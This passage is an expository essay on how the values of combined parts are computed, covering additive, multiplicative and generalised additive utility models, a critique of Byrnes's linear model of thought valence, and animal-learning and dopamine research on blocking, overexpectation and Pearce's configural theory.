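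Bacchus and Grove, in *Graphical models for preference and utility* (1995, online 2013), illustrate how the condition can fail. An agent assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. The first gamble gives each of these four outcomes a probability of 1/4. The second gives a probability of 1/2 each to being both and being neither. Both gambles offer a 50 percent chance of health and a 50 percent chance of wealth, but the average utility is 2 for the first and 2.5 for the second, so the agent prefers the gamble in which it gets both or neither.

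This would never show if the agent chose only among guaranteed outcomes, because its ranking (both, health, wealth, neither) would also fit the additive utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0. The difference of 0.5 between the gambles is a quarter of the interaction, which is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2.

The umbrella example shows a similar pattern. Suppose it rains on half of all days and the person carries the umbrella equally often. The average outing with the friend is worth (6 + 7) ÷ 2 = 6.5 if they carry it only when it rains, and (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4 if they carry it only when it is dry. An additive model gives the same average in both cases, because its average depends only on how often it rains and how often the person carries the umbrella.

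### The multiplicative form

In Bacchus and Grove's example, the agent always prefers a higher chance of health, whether or not it is wealthy, and a higher chance of wealth, whether or not it is healthy. Decision theorists call this utility independence, which means that the agent's preferences among gambles on one part do not depend on the level of the others. Utility independence is weaker than additive independence because one part can still make another matter more.

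Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made the consequences of utility independence well known in the 1970s. If every group of parts is utility independent of the rest, there are only two possibilities. Either the utility is a sum, or it has the form

$$1+k\,u(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1+k\,k_i\,u_i(x_i)\bigr]$$

Here u and each u_i run from 0 to 1, k_i is the utility of having part i at its best and everything else at its worst, and k describes how the parts interact. For two parts, multiplying out gives

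$$u=k_1u_1+k_2u_2+k\,k_1k_2\,u_1u_2$$

When k is positive, each good part makes the others worth more, and when k is negative, it makes them worth less, as a raincoat makes an umbrella less useful. As k approaches 0, the formula approaches the sum. In the health and wealth example, dividing the utilities by 5 gives the best outcome a utility of 1, and then k₁ is 0.4, k₂ is 0.2 and k is 5. On the original scale, the formula is (1 + 2h)(1 + w) − 1, where h is 1 if the agent is healthy, w is 1 if it is wealthy, and each is 0 otherwise. This gives exactly 5 for both, 2 for health alone, 1 for wealth alone and 0 for neither.

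Multiplying the raw values of the café, the friend and the rain gave nonsense because some values were negative. The multiplicative form avoids this by adding 1 before multiplying, which keeps every factor positive. It also needs only 74 free numbers for the outings with eight slots and ten options per slot, one more than the additive model.

The conditions are easier to check than they sound, because Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) reduced them to as many assumptions as there are parts. Each assumption concerns either a trade-off between two parts or gambles on a single part. The paper applied this result to a six-part planning problem in Mexico City. When there are at least three parts, it is enough to choose one and check that it is utility independent and that its trade-off with each other part does not depend on the remaining parts.

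The multiplicative form cannot represent a preference that changes direction, such as wanting an umbrella on wet days but not on dry ones. Every factor is positive, so a change that improves the plan in one situation improves it in all situations. The form also uses a single k for all interactions, so it cannot represent an agent for which two parts strengthen each other while another two substitute for each other. Bacchus and Grove point out that if each part is utility independent only on its own, and groups of parts need not be, the utility can contain a separate constant for every combination of parts. With eight slots, there are 247 combinations of two or more.

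### Sums over overlapping groups

Adding works again if the agent gives the weather and the umbrella one joint value. Rain with an umbrella is worth −5 − 1 + 5 = −1, so the place, the company and this pair add up to 4 + 3 − 1 = 6.

Sometimes one part belongs to several groups. Suppose the café has a terrace. The friends can sit inside or on the terrace, and in the rain the terrace makes the outing worth 3 less. The weather now interacts with both the umbrella and the seat. Generalised additive independence, which Fishburn introduced in 1967, allows for this:

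$$u(x)=\sum_{S} u_S(x_S)$$

Each S is a group of parts, x_S is the choice of options for that group, and the groups can overlap. A utility has this form if and only if the agent is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probability to each combination of options within each group.

Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, explain how to calculate the value of a whole plan from plans that differ from a default in only one group. For three parts, of which the second belongs to both groups, the formula is

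$$u(a,b,c)=u(a,b,\bar c)+u(\bar a,b,c)-u(\bar a,b,\bar c)$$

where a bar marks the default option. Let the defaults be no umbrella and a seat inside. In the rain, the outing with the umbrella and an inside seat is worth 6, the outing without the umbrella on the terrace is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and the outing without the umbrella inside is worth 2. The outing with the umbrella on the terrace is therefore worth 6 + (−1) − 2 = 3. Without the last term the result would be 5, because both of the other outings include the café, the friend and the rain.

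This calculation assumes that the umbrella does nothing for someone sitting on the terrace. If they can hold it over the table, the outing might be worth 5 instead of 3, and the values of the two groups no longer add up to the value of the outing. A choice between two coin tosses on a rainy day would reveal this. The first toss gives either the umbrella and a terrace seat or no umbrella and an inside seat, while the second gives either the umbrella and an inside seat or no umbrella and a terrace seat. Both tosses give the same probabilities for the umbrella and the weather, and for the weather and the seat. With the original values, both are worth 2.5 on average, but if the umbrella protects the table, the first is worth 3.5 and the agent prefers it.

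Bacchus and Grove represent such structures as graphs. In the original terrace example, lines join the weather to the umbrella and to the seat. No line joins the umbrella to the seat, because their effects add once the weather is fixed. They proved that every utility function has a graph that shows exactly which parts are independent in this sense, and that one can read the groups off it.

An agent could store one value for each group, but these values mean little by themselves. Braziunas and Boutilier give an example in which a group has a value of 10 with one option for a part it shares with another group, and 5 with another option. If one subtracts 5 from the first value, adds 5 to the second and makes the opposite changes in the other group, every whole plan keeps its value. But the first option now has 5 and the second has 10, so someone who looked only at this group would draw the opposite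 conclusion about which option the agent prefers.

### Adding forecasts

The sums so far add the contributions of the parts. A forecast for one part already includes the usual effect of the other parts, so adding forecasts counts the same reward several times.

The size of the error is easy to derive if the contributions add and the parts occurred independently of one another in the past. Let c_i be the contribution of the option in slot i of the plan. An empty slot counts as an option with a contribution of 0. Let m_i be the average contribution of that slot over all past outings. The average past outing, which is the base value b, is then worth the sum of all the m_i. The forecast for the option in slot i is its own contribution plus the average contribution of every other slot:

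$$F_i=c_i+\sum_{j\neq i}m_j=b+c_i-m_i$$

Adding the forecasts for all n slots gives

$$\sum_i F_i=nb+\sum_i c_i-\sum_i m_i=V+(n-1)\,b$$

and therefore

$$V=\sum_i F_i-(n-1)\,b$$

Adding the forecasts for n parts counts the base value n times instead of once. For the café, the friend and the rain, the forecasts were 3, 2.5 and −1.5, and the base value, which is the value of the average outing, was 1. The forecasts add up to 4, and subtracting the base value twice gives the correct value of 2.

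If all plans fill the same slots, the error is the same for each of them and the ranking is still correct. The ranking can be wrong when the number of parts varies. Suppose the person used to carry a handkerchief on random days, and it never made any difference. Its contribution is 0, but its forecast is 1, because outings with a handkerchief were worth 1 on average. An agent that adds the forecasts of everything it takes along would rate the outing higher with the handkerchief, or with any other useless object that has the same history. If past outings had been bad on average, the agent would leave all of these objects at home.

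Averaging the forecasts produces a different error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i F_i=b+\frac{V-b}{n}$$

The agent correctly judges whether the plan is better or worse than average but underestimates the difference. With eight slots, it would judge a plan that is 16 points better than the average outing to be only 2 points better. It might then prefer a plan that it knows from experience is 3 points better than average.

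The correction fails when parts used to occur together. Suppose the friend came on every café visit and on no other outings, and café visits made up half of all outings. The café and the friend each have a forecast of 4 + 3 − 2.5 = 4.5, the rain's is still −1.5, and the base value is still 1. Subtracting the base value twice from the sum of 7.5 leaves 5.5, but a rainy café visit with the friend is worth only 2. The result is too high because the café's and the friend's forecasts each include the pleasure of both, and subtracting the base value does not remove that overlap. Treating the café and the friend as one part, with a joint forecast of 4.5, removes the overlap and gives the correct value: 4.5 − 1.5 − 1 = 2.

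Woodward-Clyde's list of goals included a part of this kind: the company's ability to attract investment from its principals, who were also its shareholders. The planning committee concluded that retained earnings already measured whether the principals would want to invest, and that pay already measured whether they could afford to. Keeney reports that the committee dropped the goal as redundant. The goal was a good sign of other things the company valued, so adding it would have counted those things twice.

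### Byrnes's linear model

In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes proposes that the value of a thought is roughly a linear function of its pieces. In one of his examples, someone likes the idea of having a sandwich for dinner and then thinks of walking to a place called Saul's and eating one there. The new thought is probably attractive too, because it overlaps with the idea they already liked. Byrnes describes a concept's value as a learned heuristic that the more a plan involves the concept, the more likely the plan is to be good.

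But the thought of walking past Saul's without eating a sandwich also involves Saul's, walking and a sandwich. Byrnes himself listed several types of thoughts like this that his rule had trouble with. Someone who dislikes X will tend to like the thoughts "X is about to end", "X is false" and "I'm opposed to X", even though the brain presumably has to activate the concept of X to think any of them.

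These examples violate preferential independence, so the problem does not depend on any particular numbers. Suppose a person would rather have a holiday continue than end, and would rather have a traffic jam end than continue. If the value of a thought is the sum of the values of its pieces, then

$$v(\text{holiday})+v(\text{continues})>v(\text{holiday})+v(\text{ends})$$
$$v(\text{jam})+v(\text{ends})>v(\text{jam})+v(\text{continues})$$

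The first line means that "continues" has a higher value than "ends", and the second means the opposite. Almost everyone has both preferences, but no stored values satisfy both.

Byrnes partly solves this problem by letting the weights of the pieces depend on attention. Someone who thinks about avoiding a traffic jam may give the jam hardly any weight. But if weights can't be negative, ignoring the jam only removes something unpleasant, and the pleasure has to come from another piece. In his 2026 revision, that piece is the clear road. Researchers can test this explanation if they can find out what people are picturing without inferring it from how pleased they are.

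In the original 2023 text, Byrnes gave a different explanation. He maintained that value is roughly linear in concepts, but said that concepts can be much more complex and subtle than they looked in his examples. One such concept was the enemy as a target of indignation. He declined to go into detail because he thought the details would help people build AGI far more than they would help make it safe.

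One commenter objected that Byrnes had presented a counterexample and then constructed a separate family of concepts that fits a linear model better. The commenter called this post hoc and possibly ad hoc, and said Byrnes had given little reason to expect that such a family always exists. The commenter also asked how a person comes to have one privileged set of concepts that explains their values. Byrnes answered that he had deliberately not justified the claim, so readers had every right to be sceptical. If it was wrong, he expected a weaker version, in which value is approximately linear under certain circumstances, to be enough for the rest of his series.

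#### Rich concepts and new concepts

The commenter's objection leads to a dilemma. If concepts can be as rich as one likes, every value function is linear, because each complete thought can be treated as a concept with whatever value the person assigns to it. "The traffic jam is about to end" might then have a value of +3, and the sum would have only that term. The same is true of generalised additive models, where one group can contain all the parts. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) notes that these models can represent even "flat" utility functions, which have no internal structure. A claim of linearity that allows any concept is therefore uninformative about how people value things.

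The other side of the dilemma is where rich concepts get their values. Byrnes introduced combining pieces to deal with thoughts that have no stored value. But a person who has just heard about a new tax and is already looking forward to its repeal has never encountered "the repeal of this tax" before, so that concept can't have a stored value either. If the brain finds its value by adding the values of "repeal" and "this tax", the contradiction about the holiday and the jam arises again. If the brain uses another method, that method does the difficult part of the combining, and the linear rule applies only afterwards.

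One way to make the claim testable is to fix a list of elementary concepts in advance and allow only small groups of them. This would work partly because of a result by Bacchus and Grove. They proved that if a utility can be written as one sum that omits a certain interaction, and as another sum that omits a different one, then it can also be written as a sum that omits both. Once the elementary concepts are fixed, the person's preferences therefore determine which interactions are indispensable, and a theorist can't choose groups to suit the theory. Byrnes's claim would then be that people need only a few small groups. This could be true of food but false of politics.

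#### General concepts such as relief

Byrnes could also say that the useful concepts are general ones, which people have encountered many times. Everyone has experienced the end of something bad, even though nobody has experienced the repeal of this particular tax. "Something bad is ending" could have a positive stored value, and a new thought that includes this concept could take on that value.

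This closes part of the gap, but the brain has to know that the tax is bad before it can apply the concept. The value of one part of the thought then helps determine which other parts the thought has, so the whole calculation is not linear even if its last step is a sum.

A single value for relief would also rank some outcomes in the wrong order. Suppose a migraine is worth −10, the whine of a mosquito −1, and relief +12. Adding these values would make the end of the migraine worth 2 and the end of the whine worth 11. Most people would value the end of the migraine more, since the worse something is, the better it is when it stops. The brain would need many concepts of relief for bad things of different severity, or a rule that takes severity into account.

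#### Rules for the role of a part

Such a rule might specify how the role of a part changes its effect. Another commenter suggested something similar, a learned function that turns the value of X into its opposite in the thought of fighting against X. A simple version is

$$V=\sum_i s(r_i)\,v(x_i)$$

where v(x_i) is the stored value of a part, r_i is its role in the thought, and s(r_i) is a multiplier that the brain has learned for that role. The multiplier might be 1 for something that continues and −1 for something that ends. The end of the migraine is then worth 10 and the end of the whine 1, which is the right order. The rule also copes with longer constructions. Lifting a ban on something pleasant ends the end of it, and −1 × −1 is 1.

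A rule like this works for new combinations because it separates what a person knows about things from what they know about roles. With 50 things and 4 roles there are 200 combinations, but the rule has only 53 free numbers: 50 values and 4 multipliers, minus one because doubling all the values and halving all the multipliers leaves the predictions unchanged. Someone who has learned from toothaches, traffic jams and holidays how ending something changes its value can apply this to a tax they have just heard of, if they already have a value for the tax. An experimenter could test the rule by estimating the values and multipliers from some of the combinations and using them to predict the others.

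Byrnes could accept this rule without changing much of his account. The value of a thought would still be linear in the stored values as long as the roles stay the same, and he already lets the weights vary with attention. But he would have to allow negative weights, so the value would no longer be a weighted average, which always lies between the lowest and highest values of the pieces. He would also have to give up the idea that every piece has a value of its own, because "ends" has none and only changes the value of another piece. Most of the calculation would still consist of looking up stored values, which fits his guess that the brain's value calculation is almost entirely a lookup table, but the small remainder would determine whether a thought is attractive or repellent.

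The umbrella also fits this scheme. If a part's value is multiplied by 0 whenever something in the plan protects against it, the rain no longer counts, and the outing is worth 4 + 3 + 0 × (−5) − 1 = 6. The same rule would work for boots in snow or sun cream on a beach, even for someone who has never tried them, as long as they know what each is for. It would not help with the friend who hates cafés, because that dislike is particular to one friend, and the person has to learn about it from the friend or from a bad outing together.

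## How the values of parts are learned from combinations

Someone who goes to the café with a friend in the rain has a single experience, worth 2. They can't tell from that experience alone that the café contributed +4, the friend +3 and the rain −5. To learn these values from such outings, they have to adjust three stored values using one result.

A learner that works by prediction errors would naturally compare the reward from an outing with a prediction for the whole outing, which it can only get by combining the stored values of the parts. It therefore needs a combining rule before it has learned what the parts are worth, and learners with different rules can store different values after the same experiences. A learner could do without a rule at this stage by comparing the reward with each part's value separately, but it would then learn what reward to expect from outings that include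 each part, instead of how much each part adds.

### The Rescorla-Wagner model

Psychologists have mostly studied this problem in animals. The parts are cues such as lights and sounds, and the reward is usually food or drink. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the most influential model of how animals learn about several cues at once. As *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* explains, they modified an older rule that gave each cue its own error. They calculated the error only once, from the total prediction of all the cues present:

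$$\Delta V_i=\alpha_i\,\beta\,\Bigl(\lambda-\sum_j V_j\Bigr)$$

Here ΔV_i is the change in the value of cue i, λ is the value that the reward supports, and the sum includes every cue present on that occasion. The learning rate α_i depends on the cue and is higher for more noticeable cues, while β depends on the reward. All the cues share the same error, which psychologists call a "common error term", a name that *How common is a common error term?* discusses.

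Suppose the values of the café, the friend and the rain all start at 0 and the combined learning rate is 0.1. The first outing includes all three and is worth 2, so each value rises to 0.2. The next outing, with the café and the friend but no rain, is worth 7. The prediction was 0.4, so the error is 6.6, and the values of the café and the friend rise to 0.86. A walk alone in the rain, worth −5, then lowers the rain's value from 0.2 to −0.32. With enough outings in varied combinations, the values settle at 4 for the café, 3 for the friend and −5 for the rain.

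The model treats each trial as a single event and ignores timing within it. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how temporal-difference learning later extended the same idea to predictions that change from moment to moment.

### Blocking, overexpectation and inhibition

Leon Kamin discovered in the late 1960s that rats may learn little about a cue even if food or a shock regularly follows it. Suppose an animal has learned that cue A predicts a reward of 1. The experimenter then presents A with a new cue, X, and gives the same reward. The total prediction is already 1, so the error is 0 and X keeps its value of 0. Psychologists call this blocking. If each cue had its own error, X's value would rise to 1, because a reward of 1 always follows X.

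In overexpectation, the experimenter first trains cues A and B separately until each is worth 1, and then presents them together with the usual single reward. Their values sum to 2, so the error is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, both cues fall to 0.9. The next error is −0.8, which takes them to 0.82, and they continue to fall until each is worth 0.5, even though a reward follows on every trial. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment in which Rescorla found such a decline.

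The model also allows negative values. If a reward follows A alone but never A and X together, X's value must fall to −1 to cancel A's value of 1. X is then a conditioned inhibitor, a cue that predicts the absence of an otherwise expected reward.

These experiments can distinguish among the simple combining rules. The table shows the values that a learner using each rule would have once it stopped making errors. In the columns for blocking and inhibition, A also continues to appear alone with its reward of 1.

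| Combining rule | Blocking: A with X brings 1 | Overexpectation: A and B, each worth 1, bring 1 together | Inhibition: A with X brings 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X stays at 0 | both fall to 0.5 | X falls to −1 |
| Average | X rises to 1 | no change | X falls to −1 |
| Minimum | X rises to 1 | no change | X stays at 0 |
| Maximum | X stays at 0 | no change | no solution |

Only the sum predicts all three effects. Blocking alone would not be enough evidence for the sum, because a learner that used the maximum would also show blocking.

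### Negative patterning and Pearce's theory

Animals can also learn problems that no sum of single values can solve. In negative patterning, cue A alone and cue B alone are each followed by a reward of 1, but the two together are followed by nothing. A and B would each need a value of 1, but their values would have to sum to 0. If all three kinds of trial are equally common, squared error is smallest when each cue has a value of 1/3. A learner that adds these values expects 1/3 from either cue alone and 2/3 from the pair, so its prediction is highest on the only trials without a reward.

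One solution is to treat the pair as an additional cue with its own value. If A and B are worth 1 each and the pair cue is worth −2, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The −2 is the interaction term from the expansion of a value table. The pair cue also affects other learning, such as overexpectation. If all three cues had the same learning rate, the error of −1 would be split equally among them, so A and B would fall only to 2/3 and the pair cue would end at −1/3.

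In 1987, John Pearce proposed a theory that starts from whole patterns. An animal stores a value for each combination it has experienced, and a new combination takes on part of the value of similar ones:

$$V(P)=E(P)+\sum_{Q\neq P}s(P,Q)\,E(Q),\qquad s(P,Q)=\frac{n_{PQ}}{n_P}\cdot\frac{n_{PQ}}{n_Q}$$

E(P) is the value stored for pattern P itself, and s is the similarity of two patterns. If the cues are equally noticeable, n_P and n_Q are the numbers of cues in P and Q, and n_PQ is the number they share. The cue shared by A and the pair AB is all of A and half of AB, so their similarity is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. After each trial, the animal corrects only the value of the pattern it has just experienced.

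This theory solves negative patterning with stored values of 2 for A, 2 for B and −2 for AB. The prediction for A alone is 2 − 1 = 1, and the prediction for the pair is −2 + 1 + 1 = 0. The theory also predicts some blocking. After training with A, the predicted value of the pair AX is 1/2, so the remaining error of 1/2 is stored for AX. Half of that generalises to X, giving it a value of 1/4, compared with 1/2 if neither cue had been trained before.

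The two theories differ most clearly on summation, the response to two separately trained cues when they first appear together. If A and B are worth 1 each, the Rescorla-Wagner model predicts 2 for the pair, but Pearce's theory predicts 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Pearce's formula gives the average value of any number of cues that an animal has met only one at a time. It therefore predicts no overexpectation in the example above, because the reward of 1 matches what the animal expects from the pair.

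#### Which theory fits depends on the cues

Rats often respond more to a combination of a light and a sound than to either alone. In *Alpha-2 agonism in the locus coeruleus impairs learning*, for example, rats learned to expect food after each of three cues, a light and two different sounds. On the first day that the light and one of the sounds appeared together, the rats responded much more to the pair than to a single cue (F = 46.5, p = 0.001), whether or not they had received the drug being tested.

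In *Neural correlates of two different types of extinction learning*, rats responded at similarly high rates to an overexpectation pair and a control pair on the first day of pairing. The rats may not have added the two values, or they may already have been responding about as often as they could.

Pigeons that have learned to peck at each of two visual patterns often peck no faster when both appear together, as Pearce's theory predicts. Pearce and Edward Redhead also tested pigeons on a more complex problem, in which food followed cue A alone and cues B and C together (BC), but not all three together (ABC). The birds found it harder to distinguish BC from ABC than A from ABC. Pearce's theory predicts this, because BC's similarity to ABC is 2/3 and A's is only 1/3. In a simple additive model, BC should at first gain value faster than A, because each reward raises the values of two cues.

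Adding therefore seems to work best for cues that an animal perceives separately, such as a light and a sound. Pearce's theory does better when the cues come from the same sense and can merge into a single pattern. The friend and the café are easy to tell apart, but the ingredients of a sauce may be hard to taste separately. This tendency has exceptions, and an animal may be able to use both methods.

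### Failures to find blocking

In 2016, Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments that failed to produce blocking, and questioned how robust the effect was. Fabian Soto replied that the experiments had conceptual and methodological problems and that modern learning theories predict such failures under some conditions. Maes and colleagues maintained that their results were meaningful and called for more research on when blocking occurs.

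Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, objected to how noticeable and how independent the cues were in the 15 experiments, to the use of several test trials, and to the reliance on a single control procedure. He concluded that the experiments had tested a distorted version of the effect. His first objection fits the difference between the two theories, because animals that perceive the two cues as one pattern should show weaker blocking. A failure to find blocking is therefore compatible with the general idea of learning from errors, and blocking is a poor test of that idea unless researchers specify in advance how the animals will perceive the cues.

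Blocking can be weak in people too. *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* reports an experiment in which 200 participants judged which foods caused allergies. On average, they rated redundant foods 0.55 and comparison foods 0.61, a small difference (d = 0.15). Blocking should be stronger if people believe that the effects of two foods add up, because if adding a second food makes the allergic reaction no worse, that is evidence that the second food is harmless. Participants did rate redundant foods lower on average in the additive version of the task (0.51) than in the non-additive one (0.59), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.136).

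### Dopamine and combinations of cues

The experiments that first linked dopamine to TD learning used one cue at a time. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, tested whether the dopamine error depends on all the cues present. They taught two monkeys that juice followed picture A but not picture B. They then added picture X to A and picture Y to B and gave juice after both pairs, while still showing A alone with juice and B alone without it.

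The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts values of 0 for X and 1 for Y, while Pearce's theory predicts 1/3 for X and 2/3 for Y. When the experimenters presented each cue alone, the monkeys licked for a median of 0 milliseconds after X and 323 milliseconds after Y. They had looked at all the pictures, so they had not failed to notice X. The lack of licking after X looks closer to the Rescorla-Wagner prediction, but a monkey might lick only when it expects more than a certain amount of reward, so licking does not measure the exact value.

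Waelti and colleagues also recorded how 85 dopamine neurons responded to X and Y. Of these, 39 responded only to Y, 16 to both, none only to X, and 30 to neither. Most of the 16 had also responded to picture B before any juice had followed it, so they may have responded to X because it resembled other cues.

The neurons' responses to the juice showed a similar difference. Early in training with the pairs, juice activated 19 of 38 neurons after BY but only 9 after AX. When the experimenters later presented each cue alone without juice, only one of the 85 neurons became less active at the time juice would have come after X, compared with 30 after Y. The same juice produced different responses depending on what the other cue already predicted, which is hard to explain with a separate error for each cue. But taking the maximum of the cues' values would also give these results, because A was worth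 1 and X was worth 0.

Tests with an inhibitor add some evidence against the maximum. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes experiments in which no reward followed an established cue when it appeared with an inhibitor. Dopamine activity did not fall when no reward came after the inhibitor, but an unexpected reward at that point produced a strong burst. If the brain used the maximum, the established cue would have kept the prediction high even with the inhibitor present.

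#### Producing an error artificially

These recordings show a correlation between dopamine and learning. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether dopamine causes learning, using rats whose dopamine neurons could be activated with light. The rats first learned that sugar water was available during a sound. For the next four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound, and the sugar water stayed the same. Because the sound already predicted the sugar water, the rats should have learned little about the lamp.

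One group received one second of dopamine neuron stimulation with each delivery of sugar water, when those neurons would normally respond little. On the first trial with the lamp alone the next day, this group spent more time at the sugar dispenser than either of two control groups. One control group had received stimulation at other times, and the other lacked the gene that made stimulation possible. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference among the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). According to *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, later studies have also produced learning with this kind of stimulation.

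The most direct explanation is that the stimulation imitated a prediction error. It could instead have acted as an extra reward, with the rats learning about sugar water and stimulation separately. Steinberg and colleagues considered this unlikely because it would require two separate errors, which cannot explain blocking. They also found that pairing stimulation with one of two equally attractive flavours did not make rats prefer that flavour. The experiment shows what an error can do once it reaches the rest of the brain, but not how the brain works out the total prediction from the cues.

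#### Where the total may come from

Overexpectation is better suited to that problem, because the error appears only if the brain combines two predictions. Takahashi, Roesch and colleagues (2009) studied it in rats in *The orbitofrontal cortex and ventral tegmental area are necessary for learning*. The orbitofrontal cortex is at the front of the brain, just above the eyes, and the ventral tegmental area contains many dopamine neurons. The researchers trained rats with separate cues for food, then presented two of the cues at the same time, with the usual amount of food. During this second stage, they temporarily inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex in some of the rats.

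Normal rats later responded less to the cue that had been part of the pair, but rats whose orbitofrontal cortex had been inactivated earlier did not, even though the region was working normally during the test. Takahashi and colleagues also found that predictions in the orbitofrontal cortex were related to error signals in dopamine neurons. Inactivating the ventral tegmental area on both sides of the brain impaired learning, as did inactivating it on one side and the orbitofrontal cortex on the other. If the two regions communicate mainly within each side, the second procedure disrupts their connection on both sides while leaving one of each region intact.

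The orbitofrontal cortex seems to have a fairly specific role. *Different methods of fear reduction are supported by distinct cortical substrates* reports that rats needed its outer part for overexpectation with cues for electric shocks, but not for ordinary extinction, in which the shocks stop. The animal can detect the error in extinction from the value of a single cue, whereas in overexpectation each cue alone predicts the correct outcome and the prediction is too high only when the cues are combined. This fits the idea that the region helps produce a value for a combination the animal has never encountered.

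The decline may not erase the stored values. *Spontaneous recovery from overexpectation in an insect* reports that Rescorla found rats' responses to the original cues partly returned after a delay. This recovery should not happen if the brain simply replaced 1 with 0.5. The brain may instead keep the old value and learn something else about the cues that fades or depends on circumstances.

### Disputes over the dopamine signal

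These experiments are stronger evidence for a shared error than for the idea that the brain learns a single number from dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa call dopamine signals that resemble reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they list many observations that the standard theory cannot explain. For example, some dopamine neurons respond when an animal unexpectedly gets a different type of reward of similar value, and dopamine can support learning without any reward.

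*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments that tested the value theory directly by activating dopamine neurons while rats learned relationships between events. The rats learned which event would follow each cue, whether or not that event was rewarding, and the cues did not acquire value of their own. On this account, the lamp in Steinberg's experiment could have become a sign of sugar water, and the rats could have worked out the lamp's value from how much they valued sugar water.

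*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* proposes instead that animals learn backward, looking from a reward to its likely causes, and reports eight tests in which dopamine release fitted this idea better than TD learning. Other researchers have kept TD learning but replaced its single value with several, so that different dopamine neurons drive learning about different rewards or features.

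In Byrnes's account, dopamine errors correct a database of stored reward predictions. If dopamine also teaches the brain which events follow which cues, the brain would calculate some of those values when making a decision rather than store them. It would still have to combine what several cues predict, since blocking depends on the other cues present. But it might combine the expected events, such as two portions of food, before assigning them any value.

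### Separate errors and agreement

The older rule that Rescorla and Wagner modified compares the reward r with the value of each part separately:

$$\Delta V_i=\alpha\,(r-V_i)$$

With separate errors, each value moves towards the average reward on occasions when that part was present, which is the part's forecast. In the earlier example, where the café, the friend and the rain occurred independently, separate errors would give them values of 3, 2.5 and −1.5, while a shared error would give them their contributions, 4, 3 and −5.

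The two rules differ even more if the three parts occur only together from then on, in outings always worth 2. With a shared error, the values 4, 3 and −5 already add up to 2, so they don't change. With separate errors and a learning rate of 0.1, one outing lowers the café's value from 3 to 2.9 and the friend's from 2.5 to 2.45, and raises the rain's from −1.5 to −1.15. With more outings, all three values approach 2.

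A shared error moves the values of all the parts present in the same direction. If the learning rates are equal, the difference in value between two parts that always occur together never changes. When each part has its own error, the same outcome can lower the value of a good part and raise the value of a bad one. Values that converge by moving in opposite directions can therefore show that a learner is not using a single shared error.

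### Byrnes's consensus hypothesis

In the appendix to *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, Byrnes suggested that the brain might require all the pieces of a thought to predict the same reward. He compared combining pieces that predict different rewards to imagining a rock that is both falling and stationary, which a person cannot do because the two ideas contradict each other.

The argument that predictions of a single reward should converge holds if each part has its own prediction error. If the parts share one error, only their total has to match the reward, so one part can have a value of +4 and another a value of −5 in the same correct prediction.

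Byrnes also thought that merely imagining two things together could change their values. His example was Hitler being kind to his dog. Someone who keeps this image in mind may come to think slightly less badly of Hitler or slightly less well of dog lovers. The person receives no reward from the scene itself, so the ordinary update has no outcome to learn from. One way to express his idea is to let each part move towards the average value of the thought:

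$$\Delta V_i=\alpha\,(\bar V-V_i)$$

Suppose a person values Hitler at −10 and kindness to a dog at +4, so the average is −3. With α = 0.1, the value of Hitler rises to −9.3 and the value of kindness to a dog falls to +3.3. If the person kept imagining the scene, both values would approach −3. Byrnes did not give an equation, and other versions are possible, but any version must reduce the difference between the two values.

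He used this process to explain the halo effect, but the effect has other possible explanations. People who know that someone is kind may guess that the person is also honest because they have often seen the two traits together. They may also answer a question about honesty from their general impression of the person, without changing what they have stored about that person's honesty. A halo effect alone therefore does not show that values converge.

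#### How to test for consensus

An experimenter could ask people to rate how much they like several things separately, have them imagine certain pairs together, and ask them to rate each thing again the next day. A control group would imagine the same things one at a time. Consensus predicts that the higher-rated member of each pair will lose value, the lower-rated one will gain value, and both changes will be larger the longer people imagine the pair together. If the halo effect comes only from a general impression, the ratings should return to their original levels once people consider each thing separately.

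Animal experiments can test these rules with real outcomes. Suppose A is worth 1 and an inhibitor, X, is worth −1, and the experimenter repeatedly presents them together without a reward. Their values already sum to 0, so a shared error leaves both unchanged. With separate errors or consensus, A falls and X rises until both reach 0. Animal studies have found that an inhibitor can protect its partner from this loss of value, which counts against consensus for simple cues. Blocking also counts against consensus, which would raise a redundant cue to its partner's value. So does overexpectation, because consensus would not change two cues whose values already agreed.

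People's complex thoughts may still follow a different rule from animals' responses to lights and sounds. Byrnes described a further complication, using the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley, saving several people but killing one. The person may feel good when thinking of the lives saved and bad when thinking of the death. In Byrnes's view, reward depends on what the person is thinking, so each thought can correctly predict its own reward and the two predictions need never agree. Byrnes believed that he switched between these thoughts himself and could not hold both at exactly the same time.

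With this exception, the hypothesis is compatible both with values that converge and with values that stay apart, so researchers testing it have to specify in advance which should happen. The claim about switching is easier to test. If people cannot hold a strongly positive and a strongly negative idea in mind together, rapid measurements during a difficult choice should show their evaluation jumping between high and low values. If they combine the two ideas into a total, the measurements should show periods of a steady value in between while both ideas are active.

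## How people value combinations they have not tried

People can often decide whether a strange dish on a menu is worth ordering without having tasted it. The tea jelly that Shohamy and Daw used as an example comes from a brain-imaging experiment on such decisions. The researchers created 13 new foods, each combining two familiar foods that the participants had not tasted together, such as pesto with Nutella, popcorn with jelly beans, and avocado with raspberry. Nineteen people saw the new foods but could not taste or smell them. Another 19 tasted each new food once before the experiment.

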